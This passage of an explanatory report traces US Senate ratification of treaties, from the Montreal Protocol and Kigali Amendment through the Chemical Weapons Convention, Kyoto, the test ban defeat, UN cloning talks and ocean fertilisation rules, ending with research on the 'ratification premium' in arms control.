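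Hodel's side also damaged its own case. Benedick says that opponents, who also tried to remove him as chief negotiator, claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the suggestion.

On 18 June, the day he met his advisers, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option the State Department and the EPA had recommended. The National Security Archive calls his change of mind something of a mystery. George Shultz, the secretary of state, had pressed for a strong treaty, and the economists' figures presumably helped. The Iran-Contra scandal had also weakened conservatives in the administration that month. Some scholars point out that doctors had removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987. The White House chose not to publicise the decision, so it can't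 have been an attempt to win votes.

### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the treaty mainly because it expected the benefits to Americans to far exceed the costs. His main evidence is an EPA estimate from the time. The money figures in this table are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

| | No controls | United States cuts alone | Montreal Protocol |
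|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

According to these figures, the United States, the largest user of CFCs, would have gained by cutting them even if no other country did. This is unusual, because each country often prefers that others pay to solve a shared problem, so none acts without a binding agreement. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage, because by 2100 other countries' emissions would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if nobody had acted. The treaty more than doubled the benefit to Americans at no extra cost to them.

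Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths that the EPA expected before 2165. No one can forecast cancer deaths 178 years ahead with much confidence, and the result also depends on how heavily economists discount future lives. Sunstein acknowledges that the EPA may have wanted to make the treaty look good. He puts projected deaths without controls at more than five million, while the Council's memo counted roughly one million deaths as preventable. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fivefold, they would still have been about 34 times the costs.

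It is harder to know how much these numbers influenced the decision. The Senate passed its resolution without a formal estimate of this kind, and shoppers had turned against aerosols a decade earlier. Sunstein replies that senators and shoppers had both made a rough version of the same calculation, since the danger was frightening and the remedy seemed cheap. He uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Magraw (2008), the president of an environmental law organisation, objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. The objection is weaker for ozone, because the costs fell on a single family of products and officials used the analysis in 1987.

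### How the treaty worked

Delegates from more than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987, over half of them from developing countries. The Europeans had wanted only a freeze, but the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987, "The World and Japan" Database) also required cuts. It froze each country's use of five CFCs at its 1986 level from the middle of 1989. Countries then had to cut use to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. A freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, would start in 1992.

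The second cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided to stop it. Supporters of the cut therefore did not have to win another vote.

Developing countries that used very little of the chemicals could delay all these steps by ten years. They argued that rich countries had caused the problem, and an Indian diplomat had told Benedick it was a "rich man's problem".

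The treaty would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. This threshold reassured each large user that it would not have to make cuts while most of its competitors stayed out, which was why Reagan's staff had pushed for broad participation. But any group of countries with more than a third of consumption could have kept the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, which gave the European Community a great deal of influence.

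Limits on trade made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined. From 1993 a party that exported CFCs to an outsider had to count them toward its own consumption, which left less for its customers at home. Parties also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, outsiders would have fewer places to sell and fewer suppliers. A country that had not joined could be exempted from the import bans if the parties agreed that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

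Expert panels would review the science, technology and costs in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards. The parties could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. They would try to reach consensus, but if they failed, two thirds of those voting could decide for everyone, provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of those chemicals. The new limits would take effect six months after the parties were notified, without another round of ratification. A legislature that approved the treaty was therefore accepting future cuts of unknown size, and the treaty allowed no reservations. To add new chemicals, however, governments had to adopt and ratify an amendment.

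This design let governments start with a limit they could accept and strengthen it as they learned more. In principle, they could also have relaxed it if the danger had turned out to be smaller than expected.

### Two minutes in the Senate

About two weeks after the signing, scientists on the Antarctic expedition announced preliminary results. They had found high levels of chlorine in the stratosphere and the worst seasonal loss of ozone yet. Senators therefore had stronger evidence than the negotiators had had, although it concerned only Antarctica.

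In December 1987 the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, said he was "totally confident" that the Senate would approve the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The agency had already proposed American rules to match the treaty but would not enforce them until the country ratified it. Thomas feared that if the United States acted first, other governments might decide they did not need to join.

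The Senate ratified the treaty on 14 March 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone* reported that the 83–0 vote followed only two minutes of debate. The Ozone Trends Panel released its main findings the next day, as NASA's *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988) records.

More than 100 scientists from 12 countries had worked on the panel's study. A summary published by NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, gives the results for latitudes between 30 and 64 degrees north, roughly from Cairo to central Scandinavia. After allowing for natural variation, the panel found that average ozone there had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent between 1969 and 1986. Winter losses were 2.3 to 6.2 percent, about three times what most models had predicted. The panel also concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

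Sunstein includes the panel's work among the findings that led to the Montreal negotiations, but the panel reported six months after those negotiations ended. The senators voted the day before it published its findings, although some may have heard about them in advance. The timing probably made no difference to the vote, since the Senate had supported much deeper cuts the year before.

### Proof and a stricter treaty

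The panel's report changed DuPont's position within weeks. On 22 February, three senators reminded the company of its promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. The chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to stop production on 4 March. Greenpeace's critical report *Du Pont* quotes his reply that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month he announced that DuPont would stop making CFCs, but gave no date. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he cited the panel's findings as important new information.

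The evidence also showed that the treaty was too weak. Chlorine in the stratosphere over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, and then the ozone had collapsed. By 1988 the concentration was about 3 and rising. Even if governments held it steady, the hole would return every spring, and halving CFC use would not bring the concentration back to 2. In September Thomas said for the first time that countries would have to go beyond the protocol.

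European governments changed their position too. ICI now saw substitutes as a commercial opportunity as well as a risk. Britain deposited its ratification on 16 December 1988, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and the treaty entered into force on schedule two weeks later.

In London in 1990 the parties agreed to stop making and using CFCs by 2000. The European Community, which had resisted anything beyond a freeze three years earlier, now wanted a clear timetable for phasing them out. The parties also added other chemicals to the treaty, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. Companies found substitutes sooner and more cheaply than most people had expected, partly because the treaty had assured them of a market. AT&T, for example, helped develop a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit.

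The original limits would not have repaired the ozone layer, so the treaty's success depended on its rules for reviewing them, on scientists quickly finding clear evidence, and on industry finding substitutes. If either the evidence or the substitutes had been missing, governments might have stayed at a 50 percent cut for much longer.

### Was this a treaty before consensus?

Benedick called the protocol preventive action based on theories rather than proven facts. That largely fits what experts knew at the time. Governments signed before anyone had confirmed a loss of ozone over populated areas or proved what caused the Antarctic hole, and the Senate consented before the main findings came out. But their decisions were consistent with expert opinion, because the leading scientific assessment had already warned of large losses if emissions kept growing.

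The United States is a poor example of ratification without public support, because the American public was not lagging behind its government. Consumers boycotted aerosols more than ten years before the Senate vote, and Congress adopted a low standard of proof in 1977. By 1987 the largest American producer and a coalition of 500 companies had also accepted some international limit. The groups that usually defeat a treaty in the Senate had either already changed their position or lost the argument inside the administration.

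Europe is a better example, at least for the signing. Benedick says most governments and peoples outside the United States were unaware of the danger or indifferent to it, while IISD describes the ozone hole as a worldwide sensation that even produced rumours of blind sheep. Public interest may have grown quickly after 1985, or people may have found the hole fascinating without wanting their governments to act. Either way, European governments signed cuts that their own industries opposed and that few voters seem to have demanded. But Britain did not ratify until nine months after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, so neither country's record shows a legislature approving the treaty when both proof and public concern were missing.

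### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs and their first substitutes with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. This was an amendment, so the United States needed the Senate's consent again.

A group of Republicans asked President Trump to submit the Kigali Amendment to the Senate during his first term, but he never did. Congress instead passed a law in 2020 to reduce HFCs in the United States. The World Resources Institute's *U.S. Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Phase Down HFC Emissions* (2022) says that the EPA's rules under this law require an 85 percent cut within 15 years. President Biden submitted the amendment in 2021. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, urged senators to approve it, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate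 Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*. The air conditioning industry had forecast that ratification would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs and increase exports by $5 billion.

The Congressional Record shows that the Senate consented to the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the 64 needed. The National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022) noted that the vote would have little direct legal effect inside the United States. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chemnick that she was shocked the Senate had agreed to join. The 27 senators voted against the amendment despite business support and an existing domestic law, although the Senate had approved the original treaty unanimously in 1988.

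## Treaties refused or never in force, 1997–2026

No senator voted against the Montreal Protocol in 1988, but presidents found treaties harder to pass after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. In April 1997 President Clinton won approval for a ban on chemical weapons only after long bargaining. Three months later senators warned him against a climate treaty that negotiators were still writing, and in 1999 they rejected a ban on nuclear tests that most Americans supported. Attempts to restrict two newer technologies, human cloning and ocean fertilisation, have had difficulty at the United Nations and its shipping agency, and the Senate has not voted on either.

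### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of poison gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also bans making and keeping it, and lets inspectors visit chemical plants. The Clinton administration postponed a Senate vote in September 1996, after the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, came out against the treaty. The Senate consented to ratification on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before the convention took effect.

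The chemical industry had helped to defeat the Geneva Protocol in 1926, but it lobbied for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The association had also advised negotiators on how to inspect factories without exposing trade secrets. Like the makers of CFCs ten years earlier, these companies had more to fear if their country stayed out of the treaty than if it joined. The armed forces had little to lose from ratification, because Congress had already ordered the Army to destroy most of its chemical weapons.

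Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. He and his allies argued that inspectors could not catch every violator and that the most dangerous governments would not join. The administration accepted a long list of conditions to satisfy doubtful senators. Clinton also promised Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, that the United States would withdraw if other countries exploited the treaty's provisions on sharing chemical technology. Lott and 28 other Republicans voted in favour, leaving the opponents eight votes short of the 34 needed to guarantee defeat. Many conservatives were furious with Lott, who let it be known that he would not risk such anger again.

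### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

Governments were due to meet in Kyoto in December 1997 to agree on limits for greenhouse gases. On 25 July, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It urged the president not to sign any agreement that limited the emissions of rich countries without setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

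The resolution had no legal force, but it showed negotiators in advance what the Senate would reject. In Putnam's terms, the Senate's win-set did not overlap with that of the developing countries. Two years earlier, in Berlin, governments including the United States had agreed that the talks would produce no new commitments for developing countries. Any text that satisfied the Senate would have broken that agreement. The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level and set no limits for China or India. Clinton's administration signed it in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush cited the 95–0 vote when he rejected the protocol in 2001. It took effect in 2005 without the United States.

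The deciding obstacle to Kyoto was cost, including the fear that factories and jobs would move to countries without limits. Sunstein argues that Americans expected to gain far more than they paid under the Montreal Protocol, but to lose under Kyoto. The Senate was less hostile to a climate treaty than the 95 votes for the resolution suggest. Some senators who wanted a treaty also voted for the resolution, because asking developing countries to do their share did not commit them to opposing a finished text. Kyoto is unusual among treaties that governments expected to be defeated, because the Senate put its objections in writing before the treaty was finished.

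### Two years in committee

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear test explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. Negotiators worked on it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, recounts how the talks ended without unanimity in August 1996. Supporters therefore took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, and he sent it to the Senate a year later.

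Helms refused to hold hearings until the committee had voted on changes to a treaty on missile defences and on the Kyoto Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Clinton had submitted neither, and after the Byrd–Hagel vote he had good reason to withhold Kyoto. Helms therefore held up the test ban by tying it to a climate treaty that could not pass.

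In 1999 two senators tried to end the delay, for opposite reasons. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, began privately canvassing colleagues in the spring, avoiding anyone who might reveal the effort. He and a few allies prepared briefing books and arranged meetings with former defence secretaries and weapons scientists who opposed the treaty. By the end of September, 42 Republicans had pledged to vote against it, eight more than needed to block it. Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, wanted the treaty approved and did not know about Kyl's effort. After Helms rebuffed a letter from all 45 Democratic senators, Dorgan threatened to stay on the floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business until the Senate took up the treaty.

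Lott then surprised the Democrats by offering a vote within about a week. They bargained for slightly more time and accepted on 1 October. The agreement allowed a vote as early as 12 October and let each party propose only one amendment. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) lists 14 hours for debate, while the Arms Control Association lists 18.

White House staff had advised the Democratic leaders to refuse, because persuading undecided Republicans would take much longer than two weeks. But the Democrats had spent the summer demanding a vote and feared looking foolish if they turned one down. Many of them also thought that leaving the treaty in committee would do as much damage as losing. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether someone who was going to die would rather the world knew who had killed them. Some Democrats expected at least a simple majority, which they could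 use in the 2000 election.

The terms of the vote limited each party to one amendment. That made it nearly impossible for officials to win over doubtful Republicans by negotiating conditions one at a time, the method that had saved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

### Verification and the arsenal

Committees held hearings on three days, from 5 to 7 October, but the Foreign Relations Committee held them on only one. The White House compared this with a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which had received 23 days of hearings and nine days of floor debate.

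Verification was one of the two main subjects. The treaty provided for 321 monitoring stations around the world and for inspections of suspicious sites. Both sides accepted that these might miss a very small explosion, and the Central Intelligence Agency could not tell whether Russia was secretly conducting such tests in the Arctic. The defence secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Henry Shelton, argued that tests too small to detect had no military significance. But Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it obeyed the ban strictly while others tested just below the threshold of detection.

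The other subject was whether American bombs would still work. The Energy Department was spending $4.5 billion a year on "stockpile stewardship", a programme to check ageing weapons with supercomputers, lasers and tests of components that stop short of a nuclear explosion. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified that the programme would take another ten years to be fully ready and that confidence in the weapons would decline without nuclear tests. The three laboratory directors had endorsed the programme in 1998. Now they described the work ahead as "uncharted waters" and said that nobody could guarantee success. Under questioning they said they still supported the treaty if Congress funded the programme fully and adopted six safeguards that Clinton had promised. The last safeguard committed the president to be prepared to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify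 a critical weapon.

The directors restated their confidence in a joint letter the next day, but opponents were already quoting their doubts on the Senate floor. Any careful scientist would have declined to give a guarantee, but because the ban had no end date, ratifying it meant trusting a young programme indefinitely. Schlesinger made this permanence one of his main criticisms. American negotiators had wanted an option to withdraw after ten years and an allowance for very small tests, but dropped both because other governments objected. Either might have reassured some Republicans.

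### The attempt to call off the vote

Within days of accepting Lott's terms, the Democrats realised they would lose. Lott was willing to postpone the vote if Clinton asked him to in writing and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton made the request on 11 October but would not make the promise. The next day 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay.

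A large majority of the Senate therefore did not want the vote. But the senators had fixed the schedule by unanimous consent, so any one of them could block a change, and Helms, Kyl and a few others did. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, offered to promise that his party would not revive the treaty before 2001 except in extraordinary circumstances. Lott seemed ready to agree until the same group objected.

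The Senate needed a majority to return to the treaty on 13 October, which gave Democrats one other way to stop the vote. The motion would have failed if five of the 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay had voted with the Democrats, but all 24 supported Lott and it passed by 55 to 45. John Warner, who had helped to write the letter, said that Republicans should never have to challenge their own leader. That evening the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with four Republicans voting for it and Byrd voting "present". According to the Arms Control Association, it was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles.

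Clinton blamed partisanship, while Lott insisted that the vote was "about the substance of the treaty". Kimball, who campaigned for ratification, blames both Republican hostility to Clinton and Clinton's failure to organise a sustained campaign for the treaty in the months before the vote. The objections about verification and reliability were serious, but they cannot explain why senators who wanted more time voted to go ahead. Most opponents did not want to resume testing, but they were unwilling to be bound by a treaty not to test. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a US government summary of statements made after the vote, found a consensus among Senate Republicans for continuing the moratorium the country had observed since 1992.

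A minority of senators decided the outcome. At first, one committee chairman blocked the treaty. Later, before the public debate began, Kyl's group of 42 senators already had enough votes to defeat it. By the final vote, the opponents were a majority of 51, though some of them would have preferred not to vote at all.

### What the public knew

In the following days, Gallup asked Americans what the Senate should have done, and the Pew Research Center asked them whether the rejection was a good or a bad thing. The figures come from Moore (1999), *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle*, and Pew's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood*.

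| Group | Gallup: ratify | Gallup: defeat | Pew: rejection bad | Pew: rejection good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 59% | 29% | 47% | 26% |
| Democrats | 66% | 21% | 57% | 18% |
| Independents | 62% | 28% | 47% | 26% |
| Republicans | 50% | 39% | 37% | 37% |

When Gallup offered a third choice, withdrawing the treaty and considering it later, 44 percent of Americans still wanted ratification, 21 percent preferred withdrawal, and 19 percent favoured defeating the treaty, as the Senate did.

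Many people had not noticed the Senate vote. In the Pew survey, 49 percent had heard at least something about it, and 9 percent had heard a lot about the senators' reasons. When Gallup asked what the Senate had done, only 26 percent correctly answered that it had defeated the treaty. Yet 39 percent told Gallup they felt strongly that the treaty should have been ratified, so at least a third of these strong supporters did not know it had been defeated.

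Most voters supported the treaty but were barely following the issue. If a senator voted no, few of them would find out and fewer would remember. Conservative activists were paying attention, having heard for weeks that the treaty threatened American security, and they supplied much of the Republican Party's money and organisation. For a Republican senator, angering them and Lott was a more immediate risk than disappointing the majority.

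People who had followed the arguments at least somewhat closely favoured ratification by 68 to 29 percent, a slightly wider margin than among everyone else, so ignorance does not explain the support. But that support was probably less firm than the treaty's backers believed. According to Kimball, a June 1999 survey found 82 percent support overall and 80 percent among Republicans. Republican support was much lower in the October polls, after Republicans had had a chance to learn that their party opposed the treaty, although those polls asked different questions and the figures are not strictly comparable.

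Polls were also a poor guide to how much the treaty would matter in an election. In the June survey, voters preferred a candidate who supported the treaty to one who opposed it by 62 to 31 percent. Vice President Al Gore devoted his first television advertisement of the 2000 campaign to the treaty, but other issues decided the election. Asking people to choose between two candidates who differ on one subject makes that subject seem important, even to people who would otherwise have had other issues in mind.

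Support was similar in 1963, when 63 percent of those who had heard of the limited test ban wanted it approved and the Senate gave it 80 votes. With support at about 60 percent, one treaty passed by a landslide and another was defeated, so it is hard to treat the level of public support as the main cause of either result.

### Still not in force

After the defeat the treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, where it remains. Even a vote to approve it in 1999 would not have brought it into force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries that had nuclear technology when governments negotiated it. Two of them, India and Pakistan, had not signed it then and still have not.

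By August 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). Tonga had joined the previous month. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specified states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026). Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, which Russian officials presented as matching the American position.

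Governments have mostly behaved as if the nuclear test ban treaty were in force. They conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). IPPNW claims that every signatory is complying, but the US State Department has publicly questioned Russian and Chinese conduct since 2019. Both governments deny testing. In late 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis", and Russia replied that it would resume only if the United States did so first. A state that only observes a moratorium can end it at any time, without the notice that the treaty would require.

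### Human cloning at the United Nations

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, which made human cloning look possible. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, and nearly nine in ten Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong. By most measures, this was the consensus that campaigners for other treaties have lacked.

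The negotiators failed because they could not agree on what to ban. Reproductive cloning begins with making a cloned embryo, which scientists can also do to obtain stem cells for medical research without starting a pregnancy. The United States, Costa Rica and the Vatican considered this research the destruction of human life and wanted to prohibit all cloning. Britain, Belgium, China and others allowed the research or wanted to keep the option. Each side preferred having no treaty to accepting the other's. Supporters of a total ban feared that outlawing only reproductive cloning would make research cloning look legitimate.

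In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of a treaty on human cloning. A year later governments gave up on a treaty, and in March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that thought research cloning was compatible with human dignity could read this as permission. Britain voted against the declaration and announced that its scientists would continue research cloning.

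Governments could not agree on a definition here because they disagreed about the moral status of embryos, which better drafting could not have settled. France and Germany originally planned to ban only the practice that everyone condemned and leave the rest for later, an approach similar to the limited test ban of 1963. The plan failed because the governments that wanted a broader ban would not accept a partial one.

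### Fertilising the ocean

Adding iron to some parts of the sea makes plankton bloom. The plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. Companies have hoped to sell this as a remedy for climate change, but the blooms may poison marine life or use up oxygen. In 2008, parties to two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, agreed in a non-binding decision that only legitimate scientific research should be allowed. In 2012 a company spread about 100 tonnes of an iron compound off western Canada, and in October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment to make the restriction legally binding.

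The 2013 amendment to the London Protocol would require governments to forbid ocean fertilisation except for research that had passed an environmental assessment and received a permit, according to *Marine geoengineering*, a page from the IMO, the UN shipping agency that administers the protocol. The parties could later add other techniques that might cause widespread, long-lasting or severe harm. They would not have to wait for scientific certainty, because the protocol follows a precautionary approach.

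The amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of the protocol's parties, or 37 of 55. *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists nine acceptances. Britain accepted first, in 2016, followed by Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia and Germany by March 2020. Australia accepted in 2024, and Denmark and Croatia in May 2025. If acceptances continued at the average pace of those twelve years, the amendment would take effect in the 2060s.

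Indifference is the most likely reason more governments have not accepted the text. They adopted it themselves, and there is little sign of a lobby working against acceptance. Many may also feel that the 2008 decision is enough, since few companies were fertilising the ocean. But the high threshold slows even amendments that have commercial support. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) reports that only 15 countries had accepted a 2009 amendment that allows exports of carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed. Governments that wanted to start exporting agreed in 2019 to apply it provisionally, and twelve have done so. Provisional application works for an amendment that permits something, because willing countries gain by using it among themselves, but a ban applied this way would not stop other countries from continuing the activity.

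Private companies are now running or planning many projects to remove carbon dioxide at sea, often by methods that the 2013 amendment does not list, such as adding alkaline substances to the water or sinking plant matter. Lawyers are still debating whether the parties can change the amendment before it enters into force. In October 2026 the parties adopted frameworks for assessing research on ocean fertilisation and these two newer methods, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods*. Governments can use the frameworks to judge proposed experiments without ratifying anything, but they are not required to.

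## What studies of Senate votes and public opinion have found

President Clinton, a Democrat, accepted a long list of conditions to get the chemical weapons ban through the Senate in 1997, and two years later the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban he supported. President Nixon, a Republican, won consent to a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 by 88 votes to 2. These cases are too few to show whether the president's party made the difference. Some political scientists have therefore compared many treaties, and others have run experiments to find out what kinds of agreement the public prefers.

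### Why doves pay more

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dovish leader can win approval for an arms treaty but has to give more in return than a hawk would, usually by spending more on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium. They therefore think the saying "it takes a Nixon to go to China" is only partly right. It means that a leader with a hawkish reputation can make peace more easily than a dove, because nobody suspects a hawk of weakness.

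Their argument rests on a formal model with three Americans. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal senator casts the vote that decides whether it reaches two thirds. The endorser is a senator who specialises in defence and, like the president, knows whether the other country will comply. The pivotal senator doesn't know. All three weigh spending at home against power abroad, using this formula:

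Value = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its armed forces, and f is the same share for the other country. The first part of the formula is what the United States has left for everything else. The second part is the American share of the two countries' combined military effort, multiplied by g, which is higher for hawks.

Suppose both countries spend 25 percent of their resources on arms, and a treaty would cut both to 20 percent. With invented values of g, the formula gives these results:

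| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (g = 0.64) | 1.070 | 1.120 | 1.084 |
| Pivotal senator (g = 1) | 1.250 | 1.300 | 1.244 |
| Hawkish endorser (g = 1.44) | 1.470 | 1.520 | 1.440 |

The president, the pivotal senator and the endorser all prefer the treaty if both countries comply. If the other country cheats, both senators would rather have had no treaty, but the president is still slightly better off with it because he wanted to spend less on arms anyway. He would sign in either case, so the pivotal senator learns nothing from his signature about the danger of cheating. A president with the endorser's preferences would sign only if he expected the other country to comply, so his signature would reassure senators somewhat.

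The pivotal senator therefore looks to the endorser for reassurance. If the president wants deeper cuts than the endorser likes, the endorser can ask for a concession in return for support. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even when they know about the concession. An endorser who expected the other country to cheat would demand a larger concession, so a moderate one suggests that the treaty is safe. But senators would have to know what the president conceded and roughly how much an endorser would ask for supporting a safe treaty, which seems a lot to expect of people who rely on a colleague because the subject is too technical for them.

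As polarisation moves senators further from a Democratic president's views, or gives them more to gain from denying him a victory, he has to offer the endorser more. The model can't separate these two motives, because a senator who distrusts the treaty and one who wants to embarrass the president behave in the same way.

### Two pairs of treaties

Kreps and colleagues tested the argument on two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow, each pair with one Republican and one Democratic president.

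| Agreement | President | Main concession at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | A new submarine and bomber, which his officials already wanted | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A rise of about 4 percent in defence spending | Withdrawn |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

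Carter had cancelled a bomber and spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating nuclear weapons, so senators already thought him soft on defence. His staff looked for a senator to endorse SALT II and settled on Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military affairs. In August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases in the defence budget of at least 4 to 5 percent, while Carter had requested 3. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by nine votes to six in November, and in December Carter announced an increase of around 4 percent. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

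Kreps and colleagues treat this as a near success, citing the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who judged that the Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August. The evidence that it would have done so in December is weaker. Five days after Carter's announcement, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him again to complain that the country was falling behind militarily.

### New START

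The Moscow Treaty had limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and relied on an earlier treaty's inspections. Senator John Kerry called it as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but he voted for it, and the Senate approved it without dissent. New START lowered the limit to 1,550 and included its own inspections. Obama's officials expected an easy vote.

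The Obama administration needed the votes of at least nine Republican senators to ratify New START. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council staff, told Kreps that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could. Many Republicans deferred to Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The administration contacted Kyl at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010.

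When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. The administration kept the offer open and won over Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents endorsed the treaty in a newspaper, and Obama assured the Senate in writing that it would not limit missile defence. In December the Senate consented by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. About a third of the Republicans who voted supported it.

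The $85 billion was only partly a payment for votes. Obama agreed that the weapons needed modernising, although he said the sum was more than he would have preferred. The premium he paid for votes is only the part he would not otherwise have spent, and Kreps and colleagues do not estimate it. Almost all the money was also in the first offer, before the hardest bargaining began.

Voters had little part in this. In a Pew survey from December 2010, most Americans supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing.

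### How far the premium explains the votes

In both pairs the Democratic president's treaty came later, which weakens the comparison because the results would look much the same if treaties were simply becoming harder to pass. Relations with Moscow were worse in late 1979 than in 1972. Between the Moscow Treaty and New START, Russia invaded Georgia and the American parties moved further apart.

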